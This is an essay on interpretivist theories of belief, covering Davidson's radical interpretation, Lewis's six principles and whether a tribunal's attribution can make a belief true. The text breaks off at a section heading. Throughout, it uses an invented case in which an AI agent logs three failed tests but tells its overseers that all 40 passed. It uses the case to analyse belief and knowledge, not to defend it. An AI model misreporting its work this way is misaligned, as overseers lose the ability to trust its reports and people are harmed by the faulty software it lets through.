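# Interpretivist theories of belief, and whether attributing a belief can make the attribution true

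## Finding out what someone believes and making it so

Interpretivism, often called interpretationism, is the view in the philosophy of mind that to believe something is to be correctly interpretable as believing it. If the best overall interpretation of a person assigns her a belief, no further fact could show that assignment to be wrong. Donald Davidson, Daniel Dennett and David Lewis developed the best-known forms of the view from the 1970s on. Its main rival treats beliefs as inner states that have their effects whether or not anyone could identify them from outside. The dispute matters in practice when someone must decide officially what another party believed or knew, as courts do daily and a tribunal may have to do about an AI system.

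"Belief" has a broader sense here than in ordinary talk, where "I believe so" tends to signal doubt. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, define it as the attitude people have when they regard something as true. A person who takes there to be a mug on her desk believes that there is one, even if she hasn't thought about it all day. Philosophers class belief as a propositional attitude, a state that relates a thinker to a proposition. A proposition is roughly what a sentence expresses, so "snow is white" and its German translation express the same one. People can take different attitudes to the same proposition. One hiker fears that the bridge is down, another hopes it is, and a ranger believes it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006, revised 2023) adds that only a few of an adult's beliefs can be at the front of her mind at any one time. So not thinking of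 something at a given moment does not show that a person doesn't believe it.

An attribution is a judgement or statement that someone or something has a certain belief, desire, intention or piece of knowledge. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a woman boards up her windows, makes certain phone calls and stocks up on provisions, and an onlooker concludes that she believes a hurricane may be coming. We would naturally say that he is reporting something that was already the case. Not all interpretivists reject this view, but their theories make it harder to say what he is reporting.

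### Reporting a fact and constituting one

A doctor who diagnoses measles is reporting something that does not depend on the diagnosis, and has to change the diagnosis if the tests come back negative. In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, Searle points out that a doctor can even diagnose someone silently. A registrar who pronounces a couple married, by contrast, makes them married by saying so. Searle calls utterances of this kind declarations, because performing one successfully brings about the state of affairs it describes. Declarations nearly always need an institution and a speaker with the right position in it, so a wedding guest who says the registrar's words does not marry the couple.

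Searle borrows an illustration from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man walks round a supermarket with a shopping list from his wife, and a detective follows him, writing down everything he takes. At the exit the two lists are identical, but the shopper's was meant to guide what he bought, while the detective's was meant to record it. If the detective later realises that the man bought pork chops and not bacon, he can correct his list by replacing "bacon" with "pork chops", but the shopper cannot fix the same mistake by changing his own list.

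Umpires and judges fall between the doctor and the registrar. When a baseball umpire calls a runner out, he makes a factual claim that the runner was tagged off base, and he may be wrong. But if the call stands, the runner is out for the purposes of the game, whatever happened at the base. According to Searle, rulings work this way because some institutions need to end arguments over facts so that the side can retire or the prisoner go home. He tests for this mixture of reporting a fact and creating one by asking whether the speaker can lie. Unlike a head of state declaring war, an umpire or judge can lie in giving a ruling, because the ruling expresses a belief about what happened.

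The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the example of a scorer in a game to make much the same point against people who think that the law is whatever the courts say it is. *Final But Not Infallible* (1998) sets out his reply. The rules of a game can make the scorer's decisions unchallengeable, but there is still a scoring rule, and the scorer has a duty to apply it as well as he can. Without that rule, people would be playing a different game, which Hart called "scorer's discretion". According to *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, he accepted that judges have some discretion but denied that this turns adjudication into that game.

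A tribunal's finding, its authoritative conclusion on a disputed question of fact, resembles the umpire's call. If a tribunal finds that a company director knew her accounts were false, the law will treat her as having known from then on. All sides in the debate over interpretivism accept this. They disagree about whether she actually knew, what settles that, and whether the tribunal's own judgement could be part of what settles it.

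Philosophers mark the difference by calling something "constitutive" of a fact if it makes the fact so, rather than being evidence for it. A shadow on an X-ray is evidence of a broken wrist, while the break itself consists in the crack in the bone. For someone who takes beliefs to be inner states, boarding up the windows is like the shadow. For many interpretivists, the boarding-up, together with everything else the woman does and would do, is much closer to the crack. The word also distinguishes doubt that there is a determinate fact to find from doubt that we can find it out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* applies it to the scepticism of W. V. O. Quine, who argued that nothing objective decides between rival translations of a language, meaning that a speaker's words have no determinate meaning to find.

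### Three claims about what fixes belief

People who say that interpretation fixes belief may mean any of three claims, which are easy to confuse but have very different consequences for a tribunal.

The most modest claim is the best-fit claim. It holds that the facts about a person's behaviour and circumstances form a pattern, and that she has whatever beliefs the best-fitting interpretation of that pattern attributes to her. No one has to carry out the interpretation, just as a scatter of points on graph paper determines which straight line fits it best whether or not anybody draws the line. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, quotes Lewis, who was asking how the other facts about a man determine what he believes, not how anyone could find out what he believes. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* defends a claim of this sort and argues that it should not depend on what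 an ordinary observer can detect. If there were creatures much like humans but with the eyes of bees, it would be odd to deny that they have beliefs about ultraviolet colours merely because humans cannot see ultraviolet light unaided.

According to the ideal-interpreter claim, what someone believes is whatever an ideal interpreter would judge that she believes. This imaginary interpreter has all the relevant evidence and makes no mistakes in using it. Byrne calls only this claim interpretivism, and so he says that Lewis is certainly not an interpretivist, but most writers use the word more widely. Byrne insists that the interpreter must not start with a list of the person's beliefs, because the claim would then be trivially true.

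A case from Byrne shows that "what fits the facts best" and "what a good judge would say" are different standards, even if they agree about nearly everybody. In his example, a believer gives off rays that confuse any interpreter who comes near enough to observe him. The pattern in his behaviour and dispositions (what he would do in various circumstances) could be perfectly clear, so by the best-fit claim he has ordinary beliefs, but an interpreter who has to observe him would get them wrong. The example is outlandish, and Byrne grants that it has no force against Davidson's interpreter, who could work from a description of the evidence without going near the subject.

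The ideal-interpreter claim gives no authority to real judges. Byrne draws a parallel with ethics. Suppose an action is good if and only if an impartial observer would judge it good. Then a real person who disagrees with that observer is mistaken. In the same way, a tribunal is mistaken if it disagrees with the ideal interpreter about what a witness believed.

That leaves the actual-attributor claim, on which what someone believes depends on the judgement of the actual person attributing the belief. Curry (2020), in *Interpretivism and norms*, defends a version of it with the example of a Catholic parishioner who has been asking awkward questions in bible study and has announced that she is "not so sure about the whole Easter thing". She also comes to mass every Sunday and recites the creed. The deacon takes her at her word and concludes that she does not believe in the resurrection. The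 priest thinks that thoughtful participation in the life of the church is the surest sign of belief, and concludes that she does. Curry stipulates that the two men agree about everything she does, thinks and feels, but have different models of what believing in the resurrection involves. Curry argues that both may be right, in that she believes it relative to the priest and disbelieves it relative to the deacon.

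Of the three claims, only the actual-attributor claim would let a tribunal's verdict make itself true. On the other two, the tribunal is like the doctor, trying to find out something that was settled without it, even though its ruling is legally binding in the way an umpire's call is. In Curry's version of the actual-attributor claim, the attributor's model sets the standard, but the person must really have the dispositions that the model picks out. If the parishioner had been reciting the creed with her fingers crossed, and the priest's model required her to mean it, his attribution would be false by his own standard. So a tribunal could help to settle what counts as believing something and still be wrong about whether the party in front of it met that standard. Its verdict would be true whatever the evidence only if belief were a game of scorer's discretion, and Curry does not defend that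 view.

There is also a serious objection to giving real attributors any role. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* quotes the philosopher Robert Williams, who finds the idea bizarre as an account of what beliefs are. If one person's beliefs exist only relative to another's outlook, and that outlook consists partly of beliefs, then those beliefs need an attributor too, and so on in circles. Someone who says that a tribunal's judgement makes it true that the director knew should therefore be ready to explain what makes it true that the tribunal's members made that judgement.

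### Why a theory of belief does not settle knowledge

Tribunals often have to decide what a party knew, which involves more than what the party believed. A person can have excellent reasons to believe that a bridge is down, but she does not know it if the bridge is standing. Even a true belief can fall short of knowledge. Someone who glances at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago will form a true belief about the time, but most philosophers would deny that she knows what time it is, because she is right by luck. Most accounts of knowledge therefore also require either a good enough justification or a suitable connection between the belief and the fact it is about. Philosophers disagree over exactly what this further requirement is, and interpretivism does not settle the question.

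A theory of belief can therefore settle only part of a finding of knowledge. Even if the actual-attributor claim were correct, and a tribunal's judgement helped to make it true that the director believed her accounts were false, the judgement would not help to make the accounts false. Whether they are false does not depend on interpretation in the way that her belief might, and an accountant has to establish it.

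### An invented case: forty tests

In an invented example, an AI agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps with little human direction) is assigned to check a piece of software. It runs 40 tests, of which 37 pass and 3 fail, and correctly logs each result as it goes. The agent then tells its overseers that all 40 tests passed. They release the software, the faults cause some damage, and a tribunal has to decide whether the agent knew, when it made its report, that three tests had failed.

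The main question in this case is whether the agent still believed, when it made its report, that three tests had failed. Little else is in doubt. The tests did fail, so the truth condition for knowledge is met, and if the agent still believed they had failed because of the results it had recorded, then on most accounts it knew. The tribunal still has to choose between two readings of what happened. On one, the agent misreported what it knew. On the other, it had lost track of the failures by the time it reported, and was no longer taking account of the entries even though they were still in the log.

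The log and the report do not favor either reading, since they would exist on either one. Byrne describes a similar human case. A man out walking notices a rabbit in the grass, gives no sign of it, and forgets it before he gets home. Asked later, he says he saw no rabbits. Byrne holds that when the man noticed the rabbit, he definitely believed there was one ahead. If he had met a rabbit hunter a minute later, he would have mentioned the rabbit. Nothing he actually did showed the belief, and his later denial, though sincere, is wrong about what he once believed.

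The tribunal has the same problem as the walker, but at a different moment. Even if the agent registered the failures when they happened, the question is what it believed when it wrote the report. Would it have changed its answer if an overseer had asked at that point whether any test had failed? Would it have gone back to those three tests if someone had given it another hour? If the best-fit claim is correct and the relevant facts include dispositions, the answers may be much of what the tribunal needs. If beliefs are inner states, the answers are only evidence, and the tribunal may have to find out what was going on inside the agent when it wrote that everything had passed.

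## Davidson: belief as what a fully informed interpreter could learn

The tribunal asked what the agent would have said or done. The American philosopher Donald Davidson thought such facts were more than clues to what someone believes, because a person who knew enough of them would have nothing left to find out. He put this most directly in "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge" (1983), reprinted in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (Davidson, 2001). He writes there that what a "fully informed interpreter could learn" about a speaker's meaning is all there is to learn, and that "the same goes for what the speaker believes".

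This is a version of the ideal-interpreter claim, and it gives no authority to real interpreters. In the introduction to the collection, Davidson says that our knowledge of other minds is objective because its truth does not depend on anyone believing it. He says the same of people's opinions about their own beliefs, which can be wrong. Ellis, in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, pieces Davidson's view together from more than two decades of articles and reads him the same way. On this reading, people built the vocabulary of belief to make sense of one another, but its terms are objectively true or false of the people they describe.

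Later in the 1983 essay, Davidson imagines a fully informed interpreter, who knows everything about the world and also what does and would cause a speaker to assent to any sentence in his repertoire. This covers the speaker's dispositions as well as his actual behaviour. Davidson says that belief supervenes on facts of several kinds, including neurophysiological ones, so two people could not differ in their beliefs without differing in some of those facts. But his interpreter makes no use of neurophysiology, and in "Three Varieties of Knowledge" (1991) he says that behavioural grounds are all we have for determining what speakers mean. It seems to follow that two speakers would have the same beliefs if they had lived in the same surroundings and the same things did and would prompt their assent to every sentence, even if their brains differed.

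### From assent to meaning

Davidson reached this view through the philosophy of language. He asked how someone could understand a speaker without already knowing what the speaker's words mean or what the speaker believes. He called this task radical interpretation and adapted it from Quine, who had imagined a linguist translating an unknown language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* illustrates the procedure with Quine's best-known example.

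A rabbit runs past, and a speaker of the unknown language says "Gavagai!" The linguist can't yet tell what he means or what he thinks, but Davidson assumes she can tell that he holds the sentence true. People can recognise sincere assertion without understanding a word, as when they overhear a quarrel in a foreign language. The linguist collects more cases, with and without rabbits, and tries the sentence on other speakers. If they hold it true when and only when a rabbit is in view, she has a generalisation about when people accept the sentence.

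She then concludes that "Gavagai!" is true, when someone says it, if and only if a rabbit is then visible to the speaker. But her evidence is only about when people take the sentence to be true. To draw a conclusion about when it is true, she has to assume that these speakers are mostly right about whether there are rabbits in front of them.

People understand sentences they have never heard before, so the interpreter can't just work out sentences one at a time. She has to divide them into recurring words and find rules by which a sentence's truth conditions depend on its parts. Davidson took the form of these rules from the logician Alfred Tarski, who had shown how to define truth for a formal language. A theory of this kind for German would yield a statement like this for every German sentence: "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. Tarski assumed that the right-hand side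 translates the sentence quoted on the left. Davidson could not assume this, because the interpreter is still looking for a translation, so he required only that such statements be true.

That standard looks too lax because, since snow is white and grass is green, it is also true that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson replies that an interpreter never tests such a statement alone. A theory that yields it has probably matched "Schnee" with grass, and will misinterpret a German who points at snow and says "Das ist Schnee". The statements must also hold as laws, specifying what would make the sentence true even if snow were some other colour.

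The interpreter has to keep revising her interpretation. Suppose she finds a speaker assenting both to a sentence and to what she has taken to be its denial. He may be contradicting himself, or she may have picked the wrong word for "not". If the same thing happens with every sentence she tries, the second explanation is far more likely, and correcting her translation of that word will change how she reads everything else he has said.

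### One utterance, two unknowns

"On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme", Davidson's 1974 essay, gives an example of interpretation between speakers of the same language. You and a friend are watching boats, and a ketch sails by. Ketches and yawls both have a small second mast towards the stern, but it is in front of the rudder post on a ketch and behind it on a yawl. Your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He may have misjudged the position of the mast and formed a false belief, or he may use the word "yawl" for what you call a ketch, in which case he has made no mistake about the boat. Davidson thought the second explanation would be more plausible if your friend had good eyesight and a clear view.

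When a man calls a ketch a "yawl", his remark alone doesn't show whether he has mistaken the boat for a yawl or uses the word to mean ketch. Anyone who knew what he meant by the word could work out what he believed, and vice versa, but a radical interpreter starts out knowing neither. Davidson called holding a sentence true a "vector of two forces", meaning that it results from both what a person's words mean and what he thinks is the case.

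More evidence helps. If a friend calls every ketch a yawl, even when he is standing next to it on the quay, he probably isn't misperceiving anything, but if he does this only with distant boats and corrects himself as they approach, he probably is. You could also ask him where the small mast stands. If he answers "behind the rudder post", his belief seems to be false, but only if he means the same thing by "behind" as you do. Someone determined to credit him with a true belief could reinterpret that word as well, but would then have to explain why he uses it like everybody else when he talks about cars and queues. Eventually it is simpler to accept that he was wrong about the boat.

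An interpreter faces the same choice with the agent that told its overseers that all 40 tests had passed. If the agent had used "passed" throughout its work for any test that ran to the end without crashing, it might have expressed a true belief with a misleading word. But it had recorded three tests as failures in its log, which is evidence against this interpretation.

But the tribunal also faces a difficulty that the boat-watcher does not. Davidson's procedure starts from which sentences a speaker holds true. If the agent knowingly misreported the results, it did not hold its report true, and the dispute is over whether it did. Davidson argues that a speaker who wants others to understand him cannot systematically deceive them about which sentences he holds true. This is plausible for what a speaker says over a lifetime, but it does little to settle whether a single report was sincere.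 To settle that, the interpreter would have to consider the agent's dispositions and what it wanted, since a lie makes sense only if the liar has some reason to tell it. In a note to the same essay, Davidson accepts that a radical interpreter has to work out desires along with beliefs and meanings from the start.

### Charity as a condition of having beliefs

The linguist's assumptions are called charity, which Davidson divides into two principles in "Three Varieties of Knowledge". Coherence requires the interpreter to find some logical consistency in the speaker's thought, and correspondence requires her to take him to be responding to the same features of the world that she would respond to in similar circumstances.

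Davidson justifies the principles of charity by appeal to holism, not generosity towards the speaker. Holism is the thesis that beliefs come only in large, connected groups. Davidson argues for it in "The Emergence of Thought" (1997), where he also argues that there are no beliefs without desires. With the right vocal cords, he says, a mouse might learn to say "cheese", but it would not mean anything by the word, because nothing else in its life would give the word that meaning. A human belief likewise depends on the person's other beliefs and behaviour. If a man said that it was raining but denied that water was falling, expected the streets to stay dry, and showed no interest in umbrellas or shelter, we might at first credit him with a strange view of rain. If he carried on in this way about clouds, water and everything else, we would have no grounds for saying that his belief was about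 rain.

If that is right, a creature that failed badly enough at consistency and truth would have no beliefs at all, rather than inconsistent or false ones. Charity is then a condition for having beliefs, and an interpreter who assumes it assumes only that there is something to interpret.

Charity does not require the interpreter to agree with the speaker about everything. Davidson points out that two people who see the same rabbit run past can form different beliefs. He tells the interpreter to make the speaker as intelligible as possible, given the speaker's actions, words and place in the world. Sometimes that means finding the speaker wrong about one thing in order to find him right about others. If a child's picture books call whales fish, her interpreter should attribute to her a false belief about whales. Interpreting her "fish" as having a private meaning would avoid attributing that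 mistake, but it would make nonsense of much else that she says.

Charity alone guarantees only that the speaker is mostly right by the interpreter's standards, and the two of them might share their mistakes. Davidson answers that an all-knowing interpreter using the same method would also find the speaker mostly right by her standards, which are correct. But this assumes that an all-knowing interpreter could make sense of the speaker by that method, and anyone who suspects that a person could be thoroughly wrong about the world will doubt that assumption.

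Davidson's better argument concerns causes. He holds that, in the simplest cases, a belief is about whatever systematically causes it. If rabbits regularly cause the beliefs that people express with "Gavagai!", those beliefs are about rabbits, and they could not all be false.

In "Charity, Interpretation, and Belief" (1977), Colin McGinn objected that an interpreter can hold a speaker's beliefs steady while she works out his meanings without assuming that the beliefs are true. She could instead assume that they are false in some definite way. If she assumes that the speakers of a language believe every passing rabbit is a cat, she will take "Gavagai!" to mean that there is a cat, and can go on to interpret the rest of their language. McGinn seems right that the need to work out beliefs and meanings together does not show that most beliefs are true. Davidson can reply that rabbits cause the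 belief, whereas nothing makes it about cats rather than foxes. But that reply relies on a theory about what gives beliefs their content, and some philosophers who take beliefs to be inner states also tie content to causes. The reply defends the claim that people are mostly right, but gives little support to the claim that an interpreter could learn what they believe.

Ellis questions the second claim. Even if an interpreter cannot succeed without charity, Ellis asks why the conditions for successful interpretation should tell us what belief is. Davidson at first wrote that "all understanding of the speech of another involves radical interpretation", which would make the procedure part of everyday life, but he later gave that up. Without it, Ellis argues, the procedure bears on the nature of belief only if we already think minds are always open to interpretation, and nothing Davidson says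 about interpretation supports this assumption. Ellis does not conclude that the assumption is false. But someone who takes beliefs to be inner states could follow every step of radical interpretation and regard it as a good way to learn about them.

The nearest thing to a supporting argument in the 1983 essay concerns meaning. People speak to be understood, so others must be able to work out what they mean, and belief is tied to meaning. This is persuasive about words, since a meaning that no hearer could discover would be useless for communication, but less so about beliefs, which people often have no wish to communicate. Davidson can allow for a belief that someone keeps to himself, because in some circumstances that person would have revealed it. But he rules out a belief that would make no difference to what the person would say or do in any circumstances. His opponents can allow that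 such a belief might exist, and radical interpretation gives them no reason to change their minds.

Another objection is that even Davidson's own interpreter has too little data to reach the goal she sets herself. *Meaning, Truth and Interpretation*, which makes this objection, separates his project of showing how the meanings of sentences depend on the meanings of words from his attempt to ground meaning in neutrally described behaviour. If the objection is right, either the interpreter needs more information than Davidson allows her, or there is less to learn about meaning and belief than he supposed.

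### Ordinary irrationality

Davidson never expected people to be perfectly consistent. They contradict themselves, believe what suits them and act against their own better judgement, so the principle of coherence seems to fit them badly. But he says that consistency comes in degrees and that the interpreter has to find "consistency enough", though he gives no measure of how much is enough. He also admits that there is no useful way to count beliefs, and that the claim that most of a person's beliefs are true therefore has no clear meaning.

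Davidson's "Paradoxes of Irrationality" (1982) explains how someone can fail by his own standards and still be a person with reasons. In a story borrowed from Freud, a man trips over a branch in a park and throws it into a hedge. On the tram home, it occurs to him that the branch may be sticking out and could hurt somebody, so he goes back and returns it to where it was. He has a reason for each thing he does. Davidson adds that the man had decided, all things considered, that the trip was not worth the trouble, and that he also accepts the principle that one should act on one's best judgement. His wish to move the branch is a reason for going back, but it also causes him to disregard his principle without being a reason to disregard it.

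Davidson describes such cases by dividing the mind into overlapping parts. Each part is coherent enough to interpret, and a state in one part can cause a state in another without being a reason for it. Similarly, in self-deception, a wish that something were true helps to cause the belief that it is. An interpreter can then say that a man believes both that his accounts are false and that they are sound, and still treat him as a believer. But this means that the demand for coherence rules out fewer interpretations. If an interpreter may posit a division whenever she meets a contradiction, she can fit almost any behaviour, except that each part must contain enough related beliefs and desires to make sense by itself.

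### The interpreter's own standards

Deciding what makes a speaker intelligible takes a view about what counts as good reasoning. Davidson says that the interpreter has only her own standards of rationality to go by, and he regards this as the difference between interpretation and physics. Physicists also follow standards of good reasoning, but they do not expect to find rationality in the things they study. An interpreter has to look for it, because she can separate what a speaker means from what he believes only by asking which way of doing so makes him most intelligible as a creature with reason. (More than one way may serve equally well, which Davidson compares to measuring temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius.)

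For this reason he denies that concepts such as belief could ever reduce to physical ones. Engineers explain why an aeroplane wing bends without breaking by saying that its material is elastic. They could replace that explanation with an account of the material's microstructure without changing the subject. Davidson thinks that explaining why someone did something is different, because we want to know the person's reasons and so see what appealed to him about the action. He accepts that beliefs and desires cause actions, and so that something goes on inside people when they act. But he argues that an account which left out their reasons, however precise, would not tell us what we wanted to know.

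Timothy Schroeder doubts that any of this makes the theory normative. As Curry reports his argument, Schroeder distinguishes a scheme that sorts things by a standard from something that provides a reason to meet the standard. Davidson's theory sorts creatures by how rational they are, and counts only fairly rational ones as believers, but it doesn't explain why anyone ought to be rational. Schroeder also thinks that the existence of better and worse interpretations of people doesn't make the theory normative, because there are also better and worse interpretations of radio signals as coming from quasars, and nobody thinks this makes quasars normative.

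Curry grants that Davidson doesn't show that being rational is good in itself. He locates the norm in the interpreter. Astronomers happen to follow norms when they attribute properties to quasars, but an attribution counts as an attribution of belief only if it is subject to the norm of making someone intelligible. On this reading, what a person believes depends on how interpreters ought to interpret her. Curry adds that for Davidson belief arises together with interpretation, while quasars exist whether or not anyone studies them. He says a pattern of dispositions is a belief only if interpreters who communicate with each other treat it as one.

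The first part of this answer is convincing and is enough to meet the comparison with quasars. The second part goes further than Davidson's words about what an interpreter could learn. He did write that there is no propositional thought without communication, but that claim is about what it takes to have any thoughts at all. It does not imply that a person has a particular belief only once somebody attributes it. Even on Curry's stronger reading, an interpreter can fail to interpret someone as she ought to, so a tribunal's verdict could still be wrong.

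### Triangulation and creatures without language

Under the principle of correspondence, an interpreter takes a speaker's simplest beliefs to be about their causes, but every belief has many causes. When someone sees a rabbit, light travels from it to his eyes and sets off signals in his nerves. To explain why his belief is about the rabbit and not the pattern of light on his retina, Davidson borrows the idea of triangulation from surveying. Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, describes how a surveyor measures angles from the two ends of a baseline of known length and calculates the height of the triangle. Ludwig traces Davidson's first use of the analogy to "Rational Animals" (1982).

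In Davidson's version, two people react to the same thing, such as a rabbit, and also to each other's reactions. If we trace the causes of both reactions outwards, they meet at the rabbit rather than at either person's retina. Davidson concludes that it takes two points of view to locate the cause of a thought, and so to give the thought its content. The second person also makes it possible to be wrong. Once I have learned to connect your cry with rabbits, I will expect a rabbit when I hear it, and sometimes there won't be one. Davidson thinks only such disappointments can give us the idea that how things seem can differ from how they are.

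He also thinks that a creature without that idea has no beliefs. A sunflower that turns towards a lamp has made a mistake of a sort, but it cannot think that it has made one. Interaction by itself isn't enough either. Davidson describes monkeys with distinct calls for snakes, eagles and lions, whose companions respond by running, hiding or climbing trees, depending on the call, and he denies that they have beliefs about these animals. They lack language, by which he means more than a stock of signals. He thinks the kind of expressive power we associate with thought arrives only with words like "some" and "all", because a speaker without such words gives no positive evidence of saying that a thing has a certain property.

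Davidson's claim that animals have no beliefs is among his most disputed. *Davidson on Believers* gives his argument two premises: anything with propositional attitudes has language, and animals do not have language. It calls the argument valid but the first premise controversial. *Davidson, “Three varieties of knowledge”* (2003), a handout from a philosophy course, identifies the doubtful step as the claim that nobody could have a belief without having the concept of belief. It is at least defensible that nobody could have that concept without grasping that beliefs may be true or false, but Davidson needs both claims. A dog that digs for a buried bone, finds nothing and tries a few feet to the left seems to have had a belief and corrected it, whether or not it has any idea what a belief is.

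Davidson's demand for language fits poorly with the rest of his theory. Animals respond to their surroundings in ways that an observer can correlate with what is there, and their behaviour often makes sense given what they seem to want. It is unclear why a fully informed interpreter couldn't learn something about their beliefs from this. Davidson says that his reasons for linking thought to language fall far short of a proof, and that they depend partly on what he takes us to know about creatures like ourselves. More sympathetic readers have suggested that he meant only that we could never confirm that a creature without language thinks. But he can't easily adopt that weaker claim, because his own principle implies that if nothing a fully informed interpreter could learn would confirm that a dog has a belief, the dog doesn't have it.

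A castaway who grew up among other people and now lives alone has many beliefs that nobody will ever attribute to her. Davidson's theory allows for all of them, since an interpreter could have worked them out. In his view, though, a creature that has never communicated with anyone has no beliefs, however orderly its behaviour.

In "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987), Davidson imagines that lightning destroys him in a swamp and by coincidence turns a dead tree into a molecule-for-molecule replica of him. The replica walks to his house, greets his friends and appears to write philosophy. Davidson denied that it would mean anything by its words or have any thoughts, because it had never learned the words by encountering the things they stand for. The replica has all his dispositions, so an interpreter who knew only its dispositions would wrongly attribute thoughts to it. A fully informed interpreter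 therefore needs to know the speaker's past as well.

An automatic system that reads sensors and opens valves, but has never exchanged a sentence with anyone, would be in much the same position as the sunflower. A tribunal that followed Davidson could find that the system was faulty, but not that it knew a valve had failed. The agent that ran the 40 tests does exchange sentences with its overseers, so the tribunal could not rule out knowledge simply for lack of language. It would have to ask whether the agent had learned to use words like "test" and "failed" through dealings with other speakers and with the things they refer to, or had only acquired the habit of producing them.

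## Lewis and Williams: belief as what best fits the facts about a person

Davidson held that only creatures with language have beliefs, so on his view a dog has none, however sensibly it behaves. David Lewis set no such condition. He agreed with Davidson that we must interpret a subject as at least somewhat rational, but he asked a different question about interpretation, and his answer does not depend on there being an interpreter.

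In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines a man called Karl. We know everything about Karl as a physical system, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, the mass and charge of every particle in his body, his entire physical history, and how things would have gone in other circumstances. We know nothing about what he thinks, wants or means. Lewis asks us to solve for three unknowns: Karl's beliefs and desires in our words, the same beliefs and desires in his words, and the truth conditions of his sentences. The evidence includes facts about Karl's brain, which Davidson's interpreter did not use.

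Lewis asks "how do the facts determine these facts?" and says he is not asking how anyone could learn them. He mentions a "mighty knower" who works out Karl's mind from complete knowledge of the physics, but only as an optional way to dramatise the problem. He assumes that two Karls could not be physically identical but differ in their beliefs, so if the physical facts don't settle what Karl believes, nothing else does.

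Lewis thinks the best interpretation of Karl constitutes his beliefs because of how the word "belief" gets its meaning. We all share a rough theory of persons, made up of platitudes about how beliefs and desires relate to each other, to what people perceive and to what they do. Lewis holds that this theory implicitly defines its own terms. A system of beliefs, desires and meanings counts as Karl's if and only if it more or less conforms to the theory. That nearly every human being has such a system is an empirical claim, but it is so well confirmed that we take it for granted. So if one assignment conforms better than any other, nothing more is needed for Karl to have those beliefs. Nobody needs to have worked the assignment out, just as a scatter of points can have a line of best fit that nobody has calculated.

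This is why Byrne denies that Lewis is an interpretivist. In his usage, a theory is interpretivist only if it needs its interpreter. He imagines a bad theory on which believing that snow is white is just being disposed to produce the words "snow is white". Its defenders could add an ideal interpreter who reads off the dispositions, but the theory wouldn't need her, and Lewis's theory doesn't need its mighty knower either. The disagreement is partly about a label, but it reflects a real difference. Byrne's ideal interpreter has beliefs herself, so an account that mentions her takes some beliefs for granted, and Byrne accepts that such an account can't tell us what belief consists in. Lewis starts from physical facts, so he can at least hope to explain what belief consists in.

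### Six principles

Lewis proposes six principles for choosing an interpretation, and admits that they overlap and that he may have missed some.

Under Lewis's principle of charity, we should interpret Karl as believing what he ought to believe and desiring what he ought to desire, judged by our own standards, since we have no others. Lewis prefers a version that allows for the life Karl has led over a cruder one that would simply give him our beliefs. A single way of learning from evidence should lead roughly to our beliefs given our experience, and roughly to Karl's given his. A single set of basic values should also account for both our desires and his. We therefore attribute to Karl the mistakes we would have made on his evidence. The match is only rough, because upbringing affects people's reasoning and tastes, such as whether they like raw eel, in ways we can't fully trace.

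The rationalization principle requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what his body does. Lewis means raw behaviour, such as fingers moving along a certain path, because saying that Karl is signing a cheque would already interpret him.

The principle of truthfulness connects Karl's attitudes with his language, which in Lewis's examples is Pig Latin. If "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, Karl should want not to say it unless there is one, and should believe there is one when he hears someone else say it. He should also think that the people he talks to have the same wish and respond the same way. The principle of generativity concerns only meanings. A finite, preferably simple set of rules should give the truth conditions of all Karl's sentences, as Davidson also required.

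According to the manifestation principle, Karl's beliefs should normally show in what he could be brought to say, unless he has a special reason for deception or secrecy. The triangle principle requires his beliefs to be the same whether they are expressed in his language or in ours. If Karl is nearly certain of what "ownsnay isyay itewhay" expresses, and this sentence has the same truth condition as our "snow is white", then he is nearly certain that snow is white.

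Lewis thought that Davidson relied too heavily on beliefs as people express them in speech. He was inclined to fill in all Karl's beliefs and desires first, using charity and rationalization, and to treat Karl's speech at this stage as more behaviour to explain. Meanings come afterwards, and the manifestation principle is then satisfied automatically.

This order helps with the agent that told its overseers that all 40 tests had passed. Davidson's interpreter would start from whether the agent held its report true, which is the point in dispute. Lewis would first treat the report only as a physical event, the production of certain characters, and then look for beliefs and desires that would give the agent a reason to produce them. The agent would have had a reason if it believed that three tests had failed and wanted its overseers to think otherwise, or if it had lost track of the failures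 and wanted to report accurately. To choose between these interpretations, we have to consider how well each fits everything else about the agent.

### Rationalization as a formula

Lewis hoped to state the rationalization principle in terms of decision theory, the mathematical theory of rational choice. It treats belief as a matter of degree. A person's credence in something is a number between 0, for certainty that it is false, and 1, for certainty that it is true. A utility is a number for how much she wants an outcome. The expected utility of an act *a* is then

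$$EU(a)=\sum_{s} Cr(s)\,U(a,s)$$

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world, *Cr(s)* is the person's credence that the world is in state *s*, and *U(a,s)* is the utility for her of doing *a* in that state. The constraint is that the act Karl actually performs must have at least as high an expected utility as any alternative. (Lewis refers to Richard Jeffrey's version of the theory, which uses credences conditional on the act. That makes no difference when performing the act would tell Karl nothing about the state of the world.)

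Suppose Karl has to choose between a short path across a bridge and a long path by road, and he takes the long one. For him, the short path has a utility of 10 if the bridge is standing and −10 if it is down, since he would have to walk back. The long path has a utility of 4 either way. If we attribute to Karl a credence of 0.1 that the bridge is down, the short path has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8. That is more than 4, so on this interpretation his choice is a mistake. If we attribute a credence of 0.6, the short path has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−10) = −2, and taking the long path makes sense. Given these utilities, any credence of at least 0.3 would rationalise his choice.

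But Karl may have liked the view from the road, and other pairs of credences and utilities would also fit his choice. Charity helps us choose between them. If he has just walked past a notice saying that the bridge has collapsed, he ought to think it is probably down, so an interpretation on which he is confident that it is standing needs some special explanation.

### The state that plays the role

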